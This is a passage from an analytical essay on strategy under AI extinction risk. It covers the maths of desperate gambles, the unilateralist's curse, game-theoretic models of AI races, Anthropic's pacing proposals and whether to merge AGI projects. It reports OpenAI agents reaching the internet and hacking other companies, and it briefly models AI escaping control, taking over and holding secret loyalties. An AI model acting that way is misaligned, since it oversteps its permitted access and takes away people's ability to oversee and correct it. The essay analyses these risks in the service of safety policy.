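Many readers found talk of dying discouraging, whatever the definition. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, proposed a different way to think about the same strategy. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost certainly lose. A good player instead works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come up, without having to believe that it will.

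Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky that people should not bet on one unlikely scheme. He thought most of the effort might go into looking for outs, for example by searching for new approaches to alignment or for exceptional researchers. He also distinguished wishful thinking from work on something every successful plan would need. If survival requires both better alignment methods and a slower race, a person can reasonably work on one while doubting that anyone will achieve the other.

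Commenters replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all of humanity's outs. Suppose a known plan has a 1% chance of saving the world, and possibilities that nobody has thought of have a combined 5% chance. A drastic step that doubles the first chance and halves the second lowers the total from 6% to 4.5%, but the person taking it sees only an improvement from 1% to 2%. One commenter noted that an out may be that things are less bad than they seem, in which case the best play is usually an ordinary, sensible one.

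Another worried that it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves alignment, so even a few reckless readers could outweigh many careful ones. Ladish accepted the concern, but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He thought it was more dangerous for people not to look for good plans at all, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky predict that every plan would fail.

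### The trouble with averaging log-odds

Log-odds work well for comparing two projects whose effects are known, but not for comparing gambles. One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal gave the example of a policy that makes survival 0.5% likely and another that has an even chance of making it 0.1% or 1% likely. The second gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose it. But its average log-odds correspond to a probability of about 0.32%, so someone who maximises average log-odds would choose the first.

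The same rule can make information look harmful. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 0.55%, and a free test would show whether it is really 0.1% or 1%. The test doesn't change that chance, and its result may help people decide what to do next. Yet it lowers the average log-odds by 0.8 bits, so a person who followed the rule strictly would refuse the test unless the result helped them raise the odds by about 74% in both cases.

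Yudkowsky answered that the final goal is the probability of survival and that log-odds are a short-term guide. He compared using them to following the Kelly rule, which suits a gambler who will have more chances to bet and will eventually gain less from extra money.

This is correct if a great deal of progress lies ahead. If later work will multiply the odds by 1,000, a starting chance of 0.5% becomes 83%, while a 50/50 gamble between 0.1% and 1% becomes 71% on average, so the safer policy gives the better chance of survival. If later work will only double the odds, the gamble remains better, at about 1.1% against 1.0%. The same reader pointed out that a person who expects the odds to grow a thousandfold can't also believe that humanity has only a 0.5% chance. The comparison with Kelly therefore gives little reason for caution to someone who expects to fail.

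Counting bits also hides where the work does most good. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability that humanity's chance is 0.1% and a 10% probability that it is 50%. Doubling the odds adds 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so about 95% of the expected benefit comes from the second. This person should choose projects that would help if the hopeful estimate is right. That differs from the wishful thinking Yudkowsky criticised, because the hopeful case gets no more weight than its probability.

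### Disagreement about which side we are on

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity has more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He called this "success without dignity". He thought AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align because they learn human concepts from their training data, and that developers could train some of them to look for dangers in others. If safe systems then greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, they could speed up safety research or help demonstrate the danger well enough to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky expected society's response to be a mess, but thought flawed measures could still prevent a takeover.

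He admitted that much of this was vague, and he expected the risk to increase if developers trained AI more on the results of long tasks, as they have since done. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and, by July 2026, were hacking other companies. Those events are evidence that the safeguards were weak. They also show that some dangerous behaviour appears while people can still respond to it, which Karnofsky's view depends on.

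*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* explains the disagreement by contrasting activities where success is the default with those where failure is. Modern aviation is the first kind, since a crash usually takes several independent failures. Writing an unfamiliar computer program is the second kind, since the first few attempts seldom run. Someone who thinks AI development is like aviation should dislike anything that makes it less predictable, while someone who thinks it is like a first attempt at a program has less reason to object.

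People with similar training and the same employer can disagree about how likely failure is. Five MIRI researchers who answered a 2021 survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

The earlier figures show how sure a person would have to be that the mean is below the threshold before a gamble makes sense. If the mean is either one unit below the threshold or one unit above, doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of clearing the threshold by 13.6 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 13.6 in the second, so the person should gamble only if the first case is more likely. But if the gamble also lowers the mean by half a unit, it raises the chance by only 4.4 points in the first case and lowers it by 28.6 in the second, and the person would have to be about 87% sure of being in the first case. Since most desperate plans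 lower the mean, they make sense only for people who are both very pessimistic and very confident, and a mistake would harm everyone else too.

### When anyone can act alone

A group whose members each decide carefully can still gamble too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value separately and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The action therefore happens whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

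If the true value is V, there are N people, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − Φ(−V)^N.

When a harmful action has a value of −1, a single person takes it by mistake 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person takes it is about 50% in a group of four, 58% in a group of five, and 97% in a group of twenty.

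The same arithmetic applies to people judging whether humanity is below the threshold. Suppose humanity is actually one unit above it, and five people who could each start a drastic gamble estimate humanity's position with the same size of error. There is a 58% chance that at least one of them concludes that humanity is below the threshold, and the person who acts will be the one who has underestimated humanity's chances the most.

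Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, or take into account that their own estimate only matters if nobody else is willing to act. In one version of the model, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. They could also vote. If a majority of five people must agree before anyone acts, the chance of taking the harmful action falls from 58% to about 3%.

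A vote raises the question of who should take part. People who think an action is dangerous often don't acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could do it will lean towards going ahead. In AI, such a vote would exclude researchers who refused to build advanced systems because they thought the risk was too high.

Critics doubt that acting alone is usually bad. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Acting alone has also clearly failed, as when Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia in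 1859 and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In any case, history is a weak guide to gambles with extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower criticism that acting independently is a problem only for people who ignore what they could learn from others' inaction. This is consistent with the higher thresholds in the original model. But someone desperate enough to gamble with civilisation may be especially likely to dismiss others' restraint as complacency.

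The curse also works in reverse when everyone must agree. If a treaty to halt AI needs the approval of five governments, one of them may block it by mistake. When the treaty is really worth +1 and each government makes the same size of error, there is a 58% chance that at least one will refuse. Pessimists who give up private gambles for an international halt therefore still depend on the judgement of the most doubtful government.

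## The race to build advanced AI first

The threshold calculation used a fixed bar, but in a race the bar is a rival's progress, and the rival is also deciding how much risk to take. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson 2004, published as a journal article in 2007) models a race between two players, described by how far ahead the first player is. The players can change the variance of the race but not its mean. Each earns more the further ahead they are, up to a limit. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a simple condition, both take risks when neither has much of a lead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

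The limit on earnings causes this behaviour. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, explains why using an earlier model of two laboratories. A leader who already earns the maximum would lose more from being caught than she would gain from a longer lead, so her value curve is concave. The laggard's curve is convex because he would gain more from catching up than he would lose from falling further behind.

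The laboratories in that model choose between two research paths, and if both take the same path, they succeed or fail together. Suppose the better path works 50% of the time and the worse one 40%. A laggard that copies the leader on the better path never closes the gap. On the worse path, it has a 20% chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 30% chance of losing one. It may accept slower progress on average to get that chance, so a race can lower the mean even if no one neglects safety. Cabral proves that laggards tend to choose the worse path when the two are almost equally good. If one is much better, both laboratories take it.

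In these models, a failed gamble harms only the gambler, but a failed AI could harm everyone. Suppose the leader's AI would certainly be safe, and a laggard has a 10% chance of winning if it develops carefully. Cutting corners raises that chance to 30%, but an AI built that way has a 40% chance of killing everyone. The laggard values its own success at 1, the leader's at 0.2 and catastrophe at 0. To the laggard, careful development is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and cutting corners is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, so it cuts corners. For someone who values either side's success at 1, the mean then falls from 1 to 0.88 and the variance rises from 0 to 0.11. If failure only put the laggard out of the race, the leader would win instead and this person would lose nothing.

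### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and μ, with every level equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Abandoning all precautions raises a team's score by at most one point, so when μ is large, skill matters more than recklessness.

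Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

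s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

If each team knows only its own skill x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). More skilled teams are more careful because they are likely to win anyway. If everyone's skill is public, safety depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that safety level and still win.

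The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from these formulas.

| Enmity | Range of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity and a larger role for skill both reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, which is one reason people have proposed merging rivals into a single project. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

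The model assumes that a team taking every precaution faces no risk, so all the danger in the table comes from competition. In reality, a single careful developer could also fail, and a race might add much less to the total risk than the table shows. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast, though the direction of each effect is more believable than its size.

### Whether rivals should know where they stand

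Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. When enmity is at its highest, letting every team know everyone's skill is at least as dangerous as letting each team know only its own.

In their model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state that leads its rival by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95% chance if m is 6.

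Publishing everyone's skill then has two opposite effects. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be close cut safety drastically to get ahead. In a race with plenty of luck, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Even with no luck, the original formulas give that example a risk of about 49.5% under both public and private knowledge. The difference is large only when skill matters more, as in the table, where the risks are 8% and 23%.

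Part of the original result still holds, in that states that don't know even their own ability are never in more danger than states that do. But companies and governments always know something about their own progress, so this has little practical use.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical races. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States saw that it was slightly behind and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. In the missile race of the same period, information was private. Khrushchev boasted of huge production, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and provoked no race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them knowing how they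 ended, and there is only about one case for each combination of circumstances.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. American, German and Soviet physicists openly published work on nuclear fission while a bomb seemed distant, but American scientists began hiding their results around 1940, when a bomb looked more likely. If AI follows the same pattern, disclosing progress would reduce the danger early on and might increase it near the end.

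### When rivals can slow down together

Teams in these models choose their safety level once, but real companies can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can choose any speed between a complete pause and a maximum at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. The firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research.

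Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year when both race at maximum speed, and by 5% when both keep pace with safety research, which moves half as fast. Pacing is better for both firms if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 5% a year. Each firm is still tempted to pull ahead, because its own progress raises its profits and its rival's lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is in a middle range, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, pacing is stable but constant racing is not.

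In the pacing arrangement, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader stops at a chosen distance past the safe level and waits until either safety research or its rival reaches that point, so it can gain from pausing even if its rival does not. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they would tolerate risks that most people would not. Jones's planner, by contrast, left the AI switched off at a yearly risk of only 2%, even though using it offered 10% growth.

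Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can react. Over a long race, a firm that can see what its rival does can reward restraint and respond to a breach. In the earlier model, knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut safety, but teams in that model choose only once, so they can't use the information this way.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of a frontrunner and a laggard to reach a similar conclusion about countries. Each country can race or join a moratorium. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1 in return for better odds of winning. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In an example with two equal countries, the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves both with 0, and racing against a country that has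 paused raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If W is below about 0.21, each country does better to pause whatever the other does. If W is between 0.21 and 0.47, each does better to match the other's choice. Above 0.47, each does better to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

So a moratorium can serve a country's own interests, but only if losing is bearable. People who describe AI as the key to permanent world power are in effect claiming that W is close to 1. Countries that believed this would race even if it were false.

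*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the harm that a developer's risks do to others, and the contest for the prize. A law that made developers pay for harm to others would reduce the second part but not the third, because a developer that paid in full for the harm it caused would still worry that a rival might win.

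### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants played in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

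Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the researchers found that an opponent's unsafe choice best predicted a player's next move, raising the odds that it would also be unsafe by about 80 to 90% in their fullest analyses.

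The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just made safe choices, being further ahead reduced unsafe play, but the effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were further ahead. Each setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would hold back to avoid harming everyone. Its best evidence, which is about imitation, suggests that one reckless developer could make others reckless even if they dislike risk.

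### A wider spread or a lower mean

Critics of racing may be claiming that it makes the future less predictable or that it makes the future worse on average. In Cabral and Anderson's model, racing makes the future less predictable but no worse on average. In *Racing to the Precipice*, racing makes the average outcome worse, and its effect on the spread depends on how intense the race already is. With maximum enmity, a μ of 1 and no team's skill known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16, because an outcome with an 80% chance of disaster is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

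The case for racing is mostly about raising the expected outcome. Proponents argue that if somebody is going to build advanced AI anyway, it matters who does it first. Suppose a future led by democracies is worth 1, one led by an authoritarian rival is worth 0.6, and catastrophe is worth 0. If the democracies hold back, each side is equally likely to finish first and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If they race, they have an 80% chance of finishing first, but the risk of catastrophe rises above 10%.

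| Policy | Catastrophe | Rival leads | Democracies lead | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Race, at a 20% risk | 20% | 16% | 64% | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Race, at a 30% risk | 30% | 14% | 56% | 0.64 | 0.20 |

At a 20% risk, racing raises the mean and widens the spread, so the two aims conflict. A risk-neutral person races, while Bob and the square-root chooser hold back. At a 30% risk, racing lowers the mean and still widens the spread. A risk-neutral person races only if the risk is below about 22%, but that threshold falls to about 13% if a future led by the rival is worth 0.9 instead of 0.6. People who agree about the technical danger can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad the rival's victory would be and whether it would last.

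The example also leaves out some ways racing could cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may attack a rival before the rival acquires technology that the state expects to shift the balance of power. If racing added a five-percentage-point chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe, the mean in the second row would fall to 0.69, below the mean for holding back. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. The race would then reduce the caution that makes a democratic victory attractive.

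The rival may also be further behind than it looks. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would do so first. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. The project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### A careful company in front

A similar argument applies to companies. Suppose that a careless developer's AI would have a 25% chance of causing catastrophe and a careful developer's AI would have a 10% chance. If a careful company joins a race among careless ones and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 17.5%. But its entry may also speed up the race, leaving every developer less time for safety work. Joining reduces the overall risk only if this lost time adds less than 7.5 percentage points.

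Anthropic's founders started the company on this reasoning. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others then copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies soon take an interest in the same practices. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a danger in this position, which it calls the "Saviour's Trap". When one player has invested more in safety than the other, its better odds of avoiding ruin create a "saviour premium".

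In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, a statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. In an essay the same month, Amodei gave his reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He added that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible.

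The first of these reasons is a good argument against a pause that lets a rival overtake the leader, but a weaker one against a pause that ends when the rival catches up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement. In that arrangement, the leader gives up some profit and part of its lead but never has to fall behind. This depends on the leader knowing how close the rival is and being able to resume quickly.

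In September, Amodei had already called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of position. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the hacking by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment work. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic took only the first on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second was coordination among companies in democracies, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

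In November Anthropic went further. After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

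The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter in either case, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

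These actions are real sacrifices that a company interested only in winning would avoid, but they are small compared with the danger Amodei describes, and the company itself decides how much to sacrifice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed how to slow the race. A commercial motive is a reason to want someone else to decide how much slowing is enough, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

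### Showing rivals the evidence

Companies that want to slow down together need to see each other's progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He suggested using loss, among other measurements, to set common limits like those in OpenAI's proposal of 30 November. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing that company's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

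That exchange is modest evidence for a race to the top, because one company's openness prompted another's. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under a loss limit and still make its models much more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing other figures, including how much AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their computing power.

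Publishing such evidence can also help rivals catch up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Withholding it is reasonable if the danger comes from rivals copying Anthropic's methods, but it also preserves the hidden progress that makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. One compromise is to let trusted evaluators see the evidence and publish only their conclusions, which works to the extent that rivals believe the evaluators.

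### The United States and China

The American government has mostly let the companies set the pace. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators, which is another small sign of imitation.

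Relations with China have improved less. A state visit by President Xi produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The hotline can help keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but it gives neither country a reason to slow AI development.

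Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The models partly support keeping a lead. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and know each other's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 if it is 0.2 points ahead, but 0.8 if it is 0.8 points ahead. A laggard that can see it is far behind may also decide not to compete. But in Cabral and Anderson's model, the laggard gambles instead, and China could respond to a widening gap by taking more risks.

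The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also uses its whole lead for safety, because it has no other rival to worry about. American companies, however, are racing one another as well as China. A company with two close domestic competitors risks falling behind them if it uses the US lead over China for safety, unless they slow down too, and a voluntary accord does not oblige them to.

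## One central AGI project or several

Merging the leading American developers into one project would end the competition among them and let them use more of their lead over China for safety work. It would also put a single organisation in charge of what may become the world's most powerful technology.

### Proposals for a joint project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a merger in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading companies to combine under the US government once AGI was clearly close, with trillions of dollars from Congress and the support of a coalition of democracies. His main reason was espionage, which he thought no start-up could withstand alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a national project would need controls like those on the use of nuclear weapons, so that no person or group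 could use superintelligence unchecked. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a team separate from the people managing the risks estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development.

William MacAskill would rather share control among countries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Other countries that stopped training such models would receive a share of the equity and cheap access to the AI.

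The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine questions alone and to block any major decision, such as which values to give the AI. It could pass a major decision only with two-thirds of all votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Suppose each founder independently has a 70% chance of supporting a good decision and a 30% chance of supporting a bad one. Acting alone, the United States would approve 70% of good decisions and 30% of bad ones. If it needs five other founders to agree, those figures fall to 56% and 1.7%. The rule would therefore prevent most bad decisions but also block some good ones. Both effects would probably be smaller in practice, because close allies are unlikely to judge independently.

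MacAskill also wants protection against a founder that ignores the votes. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one of them could use a switch alone, and each had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 37%.

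Governments have not gone nearly this far. In June 2026, President Trump welcomed the idea of partial public ownership of AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* made a stronger demand in October. Between June and October, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a body could supervise several projects without merging them.

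### Racing, theft and power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine a merger of Western developers in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a merger to reduce racing among those developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams within one project could still compete, and governments could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competition also gives companies a reason to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, and a merger would weaken that incentive.

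Merging the American projects into one could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. If American companies pooled their chips, they might gain a longer lead and be able to pause when the AI became dangerous. But China could pool its own chips, perhaps faster, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A larger organisation might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it could find a pause politically difficult even with a long lead.

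The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government help to do it. It would also be a more valuable target, so hostile states might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to stop theft by weaker groups than by China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

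They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies sell their best systems to earn money, so people outside the industry get access to them. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency of the AI to serve a particular person. The project would also be closely tied to a government that already has an army. An article in Lawfare adds that secretive, centralised development conflicts with democracy, which relies on spreading power widely.

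A well-designed central project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could limit how it used its money. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these arrangements would last. A company that stops selling its best products loses customers to its rivals, but a project with no rivals would not face that loss if it stopped sharing its models.

They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They list several ways they could be wrong. Separate companies might prove impossible to secure, for example, or regulation might fail to restrain them. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so people who think the risk is much higher have more reason to favour a merger.

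They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Both arrangements also depend on the US government doing its job well. Suppose a single project is worth 0.9 under a competent government and 0.3 under an incompetent one, while several projects are worth 0.8 and 0.5. If the government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, the single project has a lower mean, 0.60 against 0.65, and a wider spread. Its mean is higher only if the chance of a competent government is above two-thirds.

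### How projects combine

The effect on the spread also depends on how the projects' results combine. Suppose each project independently has a 0.7 probability of turning out well, and a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0. A single project has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.21. If three projects each shape a third of the future, the mean is still 0.7, but the variance falls to 0.07.

Two other rules change the mean. If one bad project is enough to make the future bad, all three must turn out well, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.7³, or 34%. If one good project is enough to make the future good, the chance is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, because the outcome is bad only when all three fail.

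The results may also be correlated. The table assumes that, with some probability, all three projects have the same result, and that their results are otherwise independent. That probability equals the correlation between any two projects' results. Each cell gives the mean, with the variance in brackets.

| How three projects combine | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Full correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
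| Each shapes a third of the future | 0.70 (0.07) | 0.70 (0.14) | 0.70 (0.21) |
| One bad project ruins everything | 0.34 (0.23) | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.70 (0.21) |
| One good project is enough | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.14) | 0.70 (0.21) |

Correlation makes three projects behave more like one. Because their results tend to match, there is less chance that at least one fails, which helps when a single failure is fatal, but also less chance that at least one succeeds, which does harm when a single success is enough. AI companies use similar methods and chips, hire one another's staff and answer to the same government, so their results are probably far from independent.

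An AI that escapes human control and takes over resembles the case where one bad project ruins everything, as does the theft of a model that could help terrorists make a bioweapon, though other projects with equally capable AI might contain the damage. Finding a reliable alignment method is closer to the case where one success is enough, provided the project that finds it shares it and the others use it. So is exposing an attempted coup, since one honest project with the right expertise could raise the alarm. The division of wealth and political influence after AGI is closest to the case of equal shares.

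A merger can therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI but increase the risk of a power seizure. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, and a single such loss would be fatal. Each also has a 20% chance of being captured by people who want to seize power, who succeed only if they capture every project. A single project then has a 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% chance of avoiding both dangers, while three independent projects have a 0.95³ × (1 − 0.2³) = 85% chance. If the risk of losing control is 20% per project, the single project does better, at 64% against 51%. The two arrangements are equally safe when that risk is about 10%. But if all the projects would lose control together or not at all, three are better at any level of that risk.

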